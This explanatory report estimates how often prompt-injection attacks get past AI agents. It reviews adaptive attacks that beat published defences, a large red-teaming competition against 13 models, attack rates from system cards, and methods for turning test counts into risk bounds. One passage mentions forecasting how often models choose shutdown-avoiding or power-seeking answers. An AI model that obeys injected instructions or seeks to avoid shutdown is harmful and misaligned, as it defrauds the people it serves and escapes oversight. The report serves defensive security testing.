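The CAISI study measured how much difference this makes. CAISI tested an agent built on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then among the models most resistant to AgentDojo's attacks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI then worked with testers from the UK government's AI Security Institute to write new attacks against this model. They developed the attacks on a random sample of the office tasks and measured them on other office tasks, so that attacks that worked only on the original sample would not score well. The strongest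 new attack succeeded 81% of the time, and the new attacks also worked in the other three settings.

Both tests used the same model. The payment company would expect to lose $1.3 million a year if every attacker were limited to the old attacks, which succeeded 11% of the time, and $9.7 million if every attacker were as good as the CAISI team.

Nasr and colleagues did something similar with twelve published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero. For each defence, they chose the attack method they thought most likely to break it. The methods included programs that try a message, observe the defended model's response, and use it to write a better message. The table gives their results for some of the defences against prompt injection.

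| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text and tells the model to attend to it | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Separate filters that flag suspicious text | Above 90% |
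| PIGuard | Another separate filter | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and looks for the same actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign. The adaptive attacks also got past DataSentinel, the detector that relies on a secret key, every time.

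These percentages describe what a determined attacker can achieve after a long search, not how often attacks will get through to a company's mailbox. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a great deal of computing power, and those attacking the filters could see how confident each filter was that a message was malicious. Most people who send hostile emails will make less effort, and the filters stop some of them, which is why Nasr and colleagues still consider filters worth having. The tests also differed between defences, so PIGuard's 71% does not establish that it is the best filter.

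Automated attacks can also miss weaknesses. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. On a selected set of cases, their search program succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively broke every case. A company that relies on an automated testing product should expect skilled people to find attacks the product missed.

Adding more attacks to a fixed set doesn't necessarily help, because many of them may be the same attack in different words. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. A test with 5,000 attacks may contain only a few dozen distinct ideas, and the number of ideas is a better measure of how thorough the test was.

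### Thirteen models in a public competition

A large contest compared how well models withstand attacks by people. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran it with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed the results, with help from CAISI, in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* Over three weeks, 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes and made 271,588 distinct attempts against 13 models. The agents in the scenarios used tools such as email, wrote code, or operated a computer through its screen.

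Participants could see the conversation up to the point where their text would appear, and they knew which harmful action they had to cause but not which model they were attacking. In 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the action and its final reply gave no sign of it. Code checked most of the actions, and a language model graded the replies.

All 13 models were hijacked at least once, as CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also emphasises. Successes as a share of all attempts ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%:

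| Model | Success rate per attempt |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (most vulnerable) | 8.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 4.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (least vulnerable) | 0.5% |

Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 0.5% of the time, but participants still found one that worked in 13 of the 37 main scenarios. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, they found one in all 37. Successes accumulated at a roughly steady pace, with no sign that participants were running out of attacks.

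These rates understate the risk to the payment company, which would lose its money whether or not the agent's reply mentioned the payment. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action about 16% of the time, and its reply also met the conditions in roughly half of those cases. Opus 4.5's reply met the conditions in only about a quarter of the cases where it carried out the action, so its rate of harmful actions was around 2%, four times the headline figure.

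The choice of denominator matters as much. Participants could try an attack, look at the response, and submit it for judging only if it seemed to work. The 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions. A reader who does not know which denominator a report used could misjudge the success rate by a factor of four.

The rates that Dziemian and colleagues report average over beginners and experts, so a risk calculation can't use them as an upper bound. The researchers call them an upper bound on vulnerability to attacks of this type because real attackers usually know less about the agent, but a small number of skilled participants found a large share of the successful attacks. One person contributed a family of 63 nearly identical messages that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A company attacked by that person would face a much higher rate than the average.

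After the competition, the researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. Only 2.5% worked on Opus 4.5, compared with 53% on Qwen3 VL, a model from Alibaba. The 44 attacks in this set that had originally succeeded against Opus 4.5 transferred far better, working between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had succeeded only against weak models seldom worked on strong ones. Testing a strong model with attacks taken from a weak one will therefore underestimate how often attacks get through.

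The competition provided little evidence that more capable models are safer. The researchers compared attack success rates with scores on a test of scientific knowledge and found a weak correlation that could easily be chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores, but attacks succeeded nearly twice as often against Gemini.

### One attempt and many attempts

An attacker whose email fails can send another. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At 1% per attempt, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

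Suppose instead that 1% of attack messages always work on a particular agent and the other 99% never do. A tester who tries messages at random will again measure a success rate of 1%. But an attacker who picks one message at random and sends it 100 times still has only a 1% chance of success, because a message that fails once will fail every time. If the attacker sends 100 different messages, chosen at random from a large supply, the chance that at least one works is again 63%. A test report should therefore say whether repeated attempts used the same message or new ones.

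Real agents fall somewhere between these cases. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. CAISI tried each of its five attacks 25 times, and the average success rate rose from 57% for a single try to 80% for at least one success in 25. If every try had an independent 57% chance of working, five tries would have raised the rate to 98%. Some of the attacks must therefore have been much less likely to work than others, even with repeated tries.

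A Gray Swan test of Claude Opus 4.5, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, showed the same pattern. The last column gives the result expected if the attempts had been independent.

| Attempts | Measured success rate | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

Differences between scenarios can produce a gap like this. If attacks succeeded 9.4% of the time in half of the scenarios and never in the other half, the average success rate for one attempt would also be 4.7%. After 100 attempts, the attacker would almost certainly have broken every scenario in the vulnerable half and none in the other, for a success rate of 50%. The formula is therefore a poor way to convert a published rate for one attempt into a rate for 100, and it is better to measure both.

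The payment company's expected-loss formula is based on 60 single emails a year, so it needs the success rate per email. If that rate were 0.2%, the expected loss would be $24,000. Suppose the developer also advertised a 2% success rate within 15 attempts. Using that rate in the formula would give $240,000, ten times too high, because the 2% applies to a whole series of emails. The company could use the 2% only if it counted series instead of emails, such as four series if the 60 emails came from four attackers who sent 15 each.

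### Developers' figures from 2026

AI developers release each major model with a system card, which describes the model and how they tested it. Several cards from 2026 give attack success rates for different numbers of attempts, with and without safeguards (protections the developer adds around the model).

| Model and setting | Attempts | Developer's safeguards | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
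| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | 200 | Off | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer through its screen | 1 | Off | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer through its screen | 200 | Off | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer through its screen | 200 | On | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, web browser | 1 | Off | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, web browser | 1 | On | 0.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | On | 8.5% |

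The Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 figures come from Anthropic's cards, as reported by VentureBeat. The same model could resist every attack in one setting and fail most of the time in another, so a single score for "Claude Opus 4.6" would be meaningless. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic tested coding, computer use and browsing separately.

The safeguards made a very large difference for the Opus 4.8 browser agent and a modest one for Opus 4.6 after 200 attempts. A company that uses a model through its own software may not get all the safeguards in the developer's product. Until it has checked which ones it gets, the figures measured without safeguards are the safer guide.

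Newer models resist prompt injection better. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's results on a benchmark built from attacks in the Gray Swan competitions. Attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.2% of single attempts and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic also reported no successes against the Opus 5 browser agent in 129 scenarios. That result is compatible with a small but real success rate, and new attacks may do better than those tested, so The Decoder's headline about it, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, goes too far.

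Gray Swan has since launched a public tracker with its own results for many models. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a figure of 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Nvidia helped Gray Swan develop new tests for the tracker, but its model's last place does not suggest favouritism. Nemotron's weights are public, like those of many models that companies run on their own computers. A company that runs such a model for privacy may end up with one that is much easier to attack.

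### Why scores from different tests do not compare

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol has at least three published attack success rates for indirect prompt injection. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports an average of 3.77% in OpenAI's own automated test. On the Gray Swan benchmark, with 15 attempts, Anthropic reported 20.0% for Sol and OpenAI reported 27.0%.

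The 3.77% figure is lower than the other two partly because it is an average over single queries. The difference between 20.0% and 27.0% is harder to explain, because the benchmark name and the number of attempts were the same. The developers may have used different selections of attacks, different safeguards or different versions of Sol. OpenAI drew its 1,810 attacks from two rounds of the competition held in early 2026, and it warns that its figures for older models may reflect later versions of them. Since results for the same named model can differ by seven points, a similar gap between two models in two different cards is weak evidence that one is safer.

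The competition keeps changing. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* covers the first contest, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), about a model from the company Reflection, lists five more rounds up to August 2026. Gray Swan plans to use new scenarios and the latest models in each round. This keeps the test relevant, but a model's score in one round cannot be compared with another model's score in a later one.

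Developers may also have trained their models on attacks similar to those in the test. OpenAI uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red both to train its models and to test them. Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks in OpenAI's tests, but outside attacks from the Gray Swan benchmark succeeded within 15 attempts 8.5% of the time. The two rates are measured differently, but the outside test is the better guide to attacks that OpenAI did not design. Gray Swan gives developers the attacks that worked on their own models to help them improve their defences, and withholds others to keep the benchmark a fair test.

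Even the held-back attacks are a fixed set once anyone uses them as a benchmark. They are much stronger than the old AgentDojo attacks because skilled people wrote them against recent models. But nobody adapted them to Astra or Opus 5, and the CAISI study shows how much adaptation can matter.

Comparisons are most trustworthy when one organisation tests all the models at the same time, with the same attacks and settings. A company can use such a comparison to make a shortlist, but the ranking may not carry over to its own use. In the first competition, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 16.2% of the time when it operated a computer and 8.9% of the time when it used other tools.

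### What a company has to test itself

No published score includes the payment company's mail filter, its instructions to the agent or the people who approve payments. The company has to test these together, in a copy of the system that cannot move real money. The approvers should see false proposals mixed in with their normal work, without knowing which ones are tests. An approver who expects an attack will look more carefully than usual, so the measured rate of successful attacks will be too low.

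The tests should include attacks that pursue the goals in the company's own inventory. One such attack is an email that gives false bank details for a real supplier but contains no instructions. Benchmarks for prompt injection mostly test hidden instructions, so a good score is little evidence that a system resists this kind of fraud.

The testers should know how the defences work, see the results of failed attempts, and have time to improve their attacks. Nasr and colleagues recommend the same for developers who employ human attackers. A small company can't recruit 464 people, but it can hire a few specialists and have them start with attacks that work against strong models. Developers are beginning to pay outsiders to attack complete products. Reflection, for example, is helping to sponsor a three-week contest to attack agents in the form customers use.

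The company should record every attempt, including the failures, and note which attacks are variations on the same idea. It should also withhold some attacks from the people who adjust the filter. Otherwise they may tune the filter to the test attacks, which is the same problem that fixed attack sets have.

The result will show how often skilled attackers succeed, but the formula requires the average success rate across the attacks the agent actually meets. If most of the 60 hostile emails a year are crude copies of old tricks, the true average will be lower than the specialists' rate. The company rarely knows the mix of crude and skilled attacks, and the mix can change quickly once somebody publishes an attack that works. The company can estimate the average by weighting the crude and skilled rates by its best guess at the mix, but it should use the skilled rate for assurance.

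Rerunning the old attacks after each change to the agent or its controls takes little effort and will reveal a defence that has stopped working. A new model also needs to be tested with new attacks, because the old ones were written to exploit its predecessor's weaknesses.

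## From test results to an upper bound

Testing the payment agent gives a count of successful attacks, for example none in 600. A line of algebra turns that count into an upper bound on the probability that an attack succeeds. The bound applies only to attacks like those tested, and a capable attacker will look for a different kind.

### When every test attack fails

If an attack drawn at random succeeds with probability p, the chance that n independent attacks all fail is (1 − p)^n. A high p makes a clean result unlikely. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the value of p at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

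**(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n**

Statisticians call the shortcut 3/n the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small.

The 20 clean tests in the company's inventory bound p at 14%, which allows an expected loss of up to $1.7 million a year. If the company now runs 600 tests on the whole system, including the people who approve payments, and no attack succeeds, the bound falls to 0.5%. Sixty attacks a year would then produce at most 0.3 expected successes and an expected loss of at most $60,000. The chance of at least one success in the year would be at most 1 − 0.995^60, or 26%. These figures assume that there are 60 attacks a year and that each success loses $200,000.

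The 95% confidence level means that if p were above 0.5%, 600 clean tests in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that p is below 0.5%. Calculating that chance would require an assumption about p from before the tests. A company that wants 99% confidence from the same 600 tests gets a higher bound of 0.76%.

The company may not accept a 26% chance of losing $200,000. Bringing the yearly chance below 1% requires p below 0.0168%, or one success in about 6,000 attacks, and showing this takes about 17,900 clean tests. Each attack the company expects in a year adds 298 clean tests to the requirement. If testers mix ten hostile emails a day into the normal work, 600 tests take about three months, and 17,900 take seven years.

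The tests also have to be independent. Suppose the 600 emails consist of 12 ideas, each in 50 wordings, and all the wordings of an idea succeed or fail together. The company has then in effect run only 12 tests, and its bound is 22%. The company also has to count every set it runs, rather than repeat the test until a set comes out clean. If the true success rate against an agent is 0.5%, a set of 600 will come out clean only 5% of the time, but a company that runs 14 sets has about an even chance of getting at least one clean set.

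### When some attacks succeed

The same reasoning works when k of the n attacks succeed. The upper bound is the value of p at which a result as good as the observed one, meaning k successes or fewer, would happen only 5% of the time:

**Σ C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i) = 0.05, summing over i from 0 to k**

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n attacks succeed. With k = 0, the sum has one term and the equation reduces to the earlier one. For larger k there is no simple formula for the solution, but a spreadsheet can find it. The solution is called the exact binomial limit, or the Clopper–Pearson limit. For the payment company's 600 tests, it gives these figures.

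| Successes in 600 tests | Observed rate | Upper bound on p | Chance of a loss in the year, at the bound | Expected yearly loss, at the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.50% | 26% | $60,000 |
| 1 | 0.17% | 0.79% | 38% | $95,000 |
| 3 | 0.50% | 1.29% | 54% | $154,000 |
| 6 | 1.00% | 1.96% | 70% | $236,000 |

When few attacks succeed, the upper bound is well above the observed success rate. If the company repairs whatever let the one successful attack through, it needs to test the repaired agent before counting zero successes, because the 599 failed attacks were against the unrepaired agent.

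### The limits of testing

Engineers faced this arithmetic problem long before AI agents existed. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked how to show that software meets the strictest safety targets, such as fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours in airliners. A target this strict is reasonable, because even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

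Testing alone can't show that software has a very low failure rate. If software has run for t hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, there is an even chance that it will run for another t hours without failing. Showing an even chance of a billion hours without failure therefore requires a billion hours of failure-free testing, which is more than 100,000 years.

Fixing faults helps less and less as testing goes on, because the faults that cause frequent failures appear first. Littlewood and Strigini give figures from the testing of a command-and-control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. They also cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.

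Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back after 20 years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, say that the limit on what anyone can claim for software depends on the system and on how much testing its owner can do. They reject later writers' reading that the article set a fixed numerical limit. They also warn that with very long tests, which fast computers had by then made practical, the main doubt is whether the test equipment and the program that judges the results can be trusted.

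The payment company could run 17,900 automated attacks on the model and its filter within days, but it can't automate tests of the people who approve payments. A bug in the code that looks for the attacker's account number might also record every successful attack as a failure. The 1993 article describes a cautious way to account for such doubts by assuming that the system fails whenever an assumption behind the calculation is false. If the company thinks there is a 2% chance that its test set-up is broken, this method never gives a yearly chance of loss below 2%, however many tests it runs without recording a successful attack.

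Developers can design a system so that no single component needs such a low failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini report that under UK nuclear guidelines, nobody could assume a failure rate lower than one in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software, so plants also relied on separate safety systems. The payment company's target of one in 6,000 is nearly as strict as the nuclear limit.

### What earlier evidence can add

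A Bayesian calculation starts with a prior, a statement of how likely each value of p seemed before the tests, and updates it with the results. If every value of p from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance that the next m attacks all fail after n clean tests is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). For 600 tests and 60 attacks, this is 601/661, which leaves a 9% chance of at least one success in the year.

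The 9% is lower than the earlier 26% because it is an average over all values of p, weighted by how plausible each is after the tests, while 26% is the chance when p equals its upper bound. The 9% is reasonable for a budget, but the bound is safer for assurance because the average depends on the choice of prior.

A company may have reason to start with a more favourable prior, such as good results from the model's developer. In a simplified version, the head of payments gives a 90% chance that the agent is strong, with p at 0.01%, and a 10% chance that it is weaker. How much 600 clean tests add to confidence that the agent is strong depends on how much weaker it might otherwise be.

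| Success rate if the agent is weaker | Chance that it is weaker, before the tests | The same chance after 600 clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 0.03% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 6% |

The tests practically rule out a success rate of 1%, but they can hardly distinguish 0.1% from 0.01%, since an agent with either rate would often pass all 600. In the second case, the tests lower the estimated overall chance of a loss in the year from 1.1% to 0.9%. The company could then announce that it had met its 1% target, but that result would come almost entirely from the opinion it held before testing.

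Littlewood and Strigini found the same thing on a larger scale. They asked what an observer must believe before testing to conclude, after 1,000 hours without a failure, that a program has an even chance of running for a million hours without one. In their most favourable example, the observer already put that chance at 46% before the test.

Strong priors therefore need evidence of their own, which is hard to get. If a developer's last four models all met some standard, and nothing else is known, the same type of calculation gives a probability of (4 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 83%, that the fifth will meet it too. Even this figure assumes that the fifth model is similar to the others, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are. The payment company has the same difficulty when it borrows a published attack rate.

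### Estimating what nobody has seen

The rule of three uses only whether each attack succeeded. Two other methods use more information from a test to reason about failures that have not yet happened.

One comes from fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer feeds millions of automatically generated inputs to software to see whether it crashes. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, compared this to ecology. A biologist who samples insects in a rainforest finds some species many times and others only once, and wants to know how much of the forest's life the sample missed. In fuzzing, a "species" is a kind of behaviour, such as the path an input takes through the software's code.

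The estimate uses the number of species seen exactly once, written f₁:

**chance that the next input shows a new species ≈ f₁/n**

This is the Good–Turing estimator, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking German codes in the Second World War. If we set aside one of the n inputs, its species is missing from the others only if it appears once in the full sample. The share of inputs for which this is true, f₁/n, is therefore a good guess at the chance that a further input will belong to a new species.

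If no input has crashed the program, any crash still to be found belongs to a species nobody has seen. Böhme concludes that the chance of a new species is an upper bound on the chance of a crash. He ran a fuzzer on libjpeg-turbo, a library that reads images, and it had found no crashes after 24 hours. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance of a new species was 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had appeared exactly once, and the estimate fell to 8 in 10 million.

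In a wider test on six programs, with 8.2 months of fuzzing in total, Böhme found reasonably low bias and high precision. He also forecast how much of libjpeg-turbo's code longer runs would reach, and eight of 11 forecasts were within one percentage point. The largest error was in a forecast made ten minutes into the run, which put coverage five minutes later at 71.7% when the true figure was 83.3%. The fuzzer had found a way into new parts of the program. The estimator assumes that the chances of finding each species stay roughly constant, but they change because the fuzzer builds new inputs from earlier ones that reached new code.

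The payment company could sort the agent's reactions to its 600 test emails into kinds, such as ignoring the hidden instruction, querying it with a colleague, or starting a payment and then dropping it. If 12 kinds appeared once each, the chance that the next email produces an unfamiliar reaction is about 12/600, or 2%. The rule of three already gives a tighter upper bound of 0.5% on successful attacks, because the 2% covers all unfamiliar reactions, most of which would be harmless. In the fuzzing example, too, the rule of three would give a bound on crashes about 30 times lower than the Good–Turing figure. The 2% is more useful for deciding when to stop testing, because the company is still learning from tests of the same sort while new kinds of reaction keep turning up. Lee and Böhme, in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, describe stopping once the estimated chance of anything new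 falls below a chosen threshold.

With only 600 tests, the estimate is also rough. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which uses the estimator for another purpose, gives a guarantee from earlier mathematical work. With probability 1 − γ, the error after n tests is at most 1/n + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ)/n). For 600 tests and 95% confidence, this limit is 21 percentage points, so the company could guarantee only that the true value behind its 2% estimate is below 23%. The typical error is smaller, about four points or less, but that can still be larger than the estimate. The method suits fuzzing because fuzzers run millions of tests.

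Researchers have begun to adapt the estimator to AI. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends it to situations that appear in a test set too few times to support a reliable judgement, as well as those that never appear. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops a version that stays valid when testers use the results so far to decide whether to continue. It also notes that software testers usually want to cover all possible inputs evenly, whereas AI developers want to cover the inputs that users will actually send.

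### Forecasting from near misses

The second method uses attacks that nearly work. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a message that fails once may succeed on its hundredth try. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) calls the share of tries on which a message produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. Two messages that each failed on a single try may have elicitation probabilities of 0.001% and 5%, a useful difference that a count of successes misses.

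The method forecasts how high the elicitation probability of the most dangerous message will be when there are many more messages than in the test. It has three steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability q of each test message and convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln q). A higher q gives a higher score.
2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of messages that score above ψ. The slope a is negative, because high scores are rare.
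3. Extend the line. The score that one message in n exceeds is ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a, and the matching probability is q(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n))).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. For many kinds of data, the largest values in big samples follow one of three standard patterns. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution, which makes the line straight for high scores.

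The line means that −ln q shrinks by the same factor each time the number of messages grows tenfold. Suppose the payment company tries each of 1,000 messages many times and finds that the top 1 in 100 work at least 0.1% of the time, and the best works 1% of the time.

| Rarity of the message | −ln q | Elicitation probability q | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6.91 | 0.1% | measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.61 | 1% | measured |
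| 1 in 10,000 | 3.07 | 4.6% | forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.05 | 13% | forecast |

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested the method on Anthropic's own models. They had a model write 100,000 messages for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, all meant to draw out instructions. They used between 100 and 1,000 of the messages to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 messages to 90,000. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, gave worse forecasts on average.

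A factor of ten is a wide margin, and some forecasts missed by much more. The forecasts were also too low 34% of the time, so a company that used one as an upper bound would be wrong about that often. Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates among the improvements still to make.

Most of these tests measured the chance of one specific sentence, which a researcher can read directly from the model's internal probabilities. An agent's harmful action may take several steps and be worded in many ways, so the company would have to run each message hundreds of times to estimate the chance of that action. In a test closer to this, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 messages and checked them for a telltale keyword. The forecasts were good, off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, but the experiment was smaller and covered only one model.

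They also tested behaviour without an attacker. They gave a model 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as a description of its job as a medical or sales assistant, and asked multiple-choice questions in which one answer was to seek power or avoid being shut down. The forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by five percentage points on average. The average error was 14 points when no instructions in the test sample had pushed the probability above 50%, which is when a forecast is most needed. A multiple-choice answer is also weak evidence of what an agent would do with real tools.

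### Attackers choose their attacks

All these methods assume that the attacks in the test and the attacks in use come from the same distribution. The most serious objection to using test results as a bound is that real attackers instead pick the message they think will work.

Suppose that one message in 10,000 always works on the payment agent and the rest never do. For messages drawn at random, p is 0.01%, and 600 random tests would miss the dangerous message 94% of the time. The company would then correctly report a bound of 0.5%. But an attacker who found the message would succeed every time, and sending it 60 times would cost the company $12 million. Testing 17,900 random messages would probably uncover this one, but would almost certainly miss a one-in-ten-million message.

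In the CAISI study, attacks written for one particular model raised the success rate from 11% to 81%. Jones and colleagues restrict their misuse tests to attackers who don't adapt, and leave changes in the distribution to future work. Böhme limits his claims to inputs that the fuzzer can generate. Likewise, a company that tests only text learns nothing about instructions hidden in images.

The bound still has some value despite this objection, because many hostile emails copy known tricks, and a random sample of known tricks is a fair test for those. But the bound is very sensitive to exceptions. If one of the 60 attacks in a year is certain to work, the limit on expected successes rises from 0.3 to 1.3, and the limit on expected loss from $60,000 to $259,000.

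### Searching for the worst case

Testers could search for the most effective attack they can find, as in the adaptive attacks on published defences, rather than sample attacks. The company then treats the highest success rate they reach as the rate it will face.

If the testers find an email that works 30% of the time, the worst case is at least 30%. If they find nothing, the company learns only that these testers failed in the time they had. The search therefore gives a lower bound on the worst case, but the company wants an upper bound.

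Jones and colleagues describe how a search can overstate risk by turning up a failure too rare ever to happen in ordinary use, or understate it by missing a real failure after looking in the wrong place or stopping too soon. The first error matters less for security than for accidents, because an attacker who knows about a rare failure can cause it on purpose.

### Bounds for a stated level of effort

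A better reply is to count a whole attempt by an attacker with stated skills, knowledge and time as one test, rather than a single email. For instance, one specialist who knows how the defences work might get two days to prepare and then send a series of up to 15 emails. If 30 independent attempts like this all fail, solving (1 − p)^30 = 0.05 gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 9.5% on the chance that such an attacker succeeds. The specialist can adapt within the two days, so the company's tests now include adaptation.

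The payment company could then split its 60 hostile emails by how much effort went into them. In this hypothetical example, 45 use copied tricks and the other 15 come from one skilled attacker.

| Type of attacker | Expected per year | Clean tests | Upper bound on success | Expected successes at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends one copied email | 45 | 600 emails | 0.61% | 0.28 |
| Specialist, two days, series of 15 emails | 1 | 30 attempts | 11.6% | 0.12 |
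| Anyone with more skill or time | assumed to be 0 | none | 100% | 0 |

The total rounds to 0.39, or about $78,000 a year if each successful series causes one loss. The table's bounds are slightly higher than 0.5% and 9.5% because each uses 97.5% confidence, which keeps confidence in the total at 95%. If each were at 95%, both could be right as little as 90% of the time.

The zero in the last row is the company's assumption that no attacker will have more skill or time than the testers had. If one attacker a year does, the test results can't limit the estimate of that attacker's chance of success, and the bound on the expected loss rises to $278,000. The company needs evidence about who attacks such agents, and how often, to support this assumption.

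Testing at high effort also takes a lot of specialists' time. Thirty attempts of two days each take 60 days and give a bound of around 10%. To bring the bound on the yearly chance of a loss from one such attacker below 1%, the company would need 298 clean attempts. The attempts are also unlikely to be fully independent, because specialists learn from the same publications. The competition among human attackers showed that a few people can be far better than the rest, so a bound based on 30 typical specialists doesn't cover the best ones.

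The extrapolation method can help estimate the risk from an attacker who generates many messages, for example 100,000, tries them all on a private copy of the agent, and sends only the best. In the invented forecast above, the best message would work about 13% of the time. If all 60 emails were that good, the expected loss would be about $1.5 million a year. This forecast assumes that the attacker generates messages the same way as the testers and learns nothing from the failures. An attacker who uses each result to improve the next message could do better.

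### Retesting after every change

A bound applies only to the version of the agent that was tested. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, with no limit to how much worse the new fault might be. They see no way to become confident in a repair except to run the software for a long time without a failure caused by the repair. Failure-free tests from before the repair regain their value only as that confidence grows.

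For an agent, a new model, an extra tool or an edited instruction is the same sort of change. If the payment agent changes six times a year, the company needs six sets of tests. Each set has up to a 5% chance of giving a bound that is too low, so the chance that at least one of the six is too low could be as high as 26%. To be 95% confident in all six bounds of 0.5%, the company would need 956 clean tests after each change instead of 600. At ten tests a day with human approvers, that would take about five months, so the company would have to change the agent less often or accept a higher bound.

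An unchanged agent may still need retesting, because somebody may publish a new attack. Jones and colleagues suggest applying their method continuously to live traffic. The company would keep measuring how close the most dangerous recent messages came to working, and forecast how long the agent could run before one succeeded. Live traffic includes whatever attackers are currently sending, so differences between test and use affect the forecast less. It would still give little warning of an attacker who practised in private and sent a single email.

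## Combining several controls, and limits set by design

Testing the whole payment system is slow because a person has to approve or reject every test payment. Testing each control separately is faster, but multiplying the failure rates can understate the risk, because attacks that defeat one control may also defeat the others. Suppose the email filter misses 10% of attacks, the model obeys 5%, and the person who approves payments misses 20%. Multiplying these rates gives 0.1%, or one attack in 1,000, but the share of attacks that get past all three controls could be as high as 5%.

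### The limit on combined failure

Suppose the testers try the same 1,000 attacks on each control. The filter misses 100, the model obeys 50 and the approver misses 200. An attack succeeds only if it defeats all three. If the controls fail independently, the model obeys 5% of the 100 attacks that pass the filter, which leaves five. The approver misses 20% of those, which leaves one.

At the other extreme, the 50 attacks that the model obeys may all be among the 100 that the filter misses and the 200 that the approver misses. Then all 50 succeed. The number can't be higher, because the model ignores the other 950. The same argument works for any set of controls:

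**chance that every control fails ≤ the lowest failure rate of any one control**

With 60 attacks a year and $200,000 lost per successful attack, the company would expect to lose $12,000 a year if the controls were independent, and $600,000 if their failures overlapped completely. A company that knows only the separate rates should use the higher figure for assurance. A fourth control would lower that figure only if it missed fewer than 5% of attacks by itself. The higher figure assumes that the control with the lowest miss rate works as well alongside the others as it did alone. If that control is a person, knowing that a filter has already checked the emails could make them less careful.

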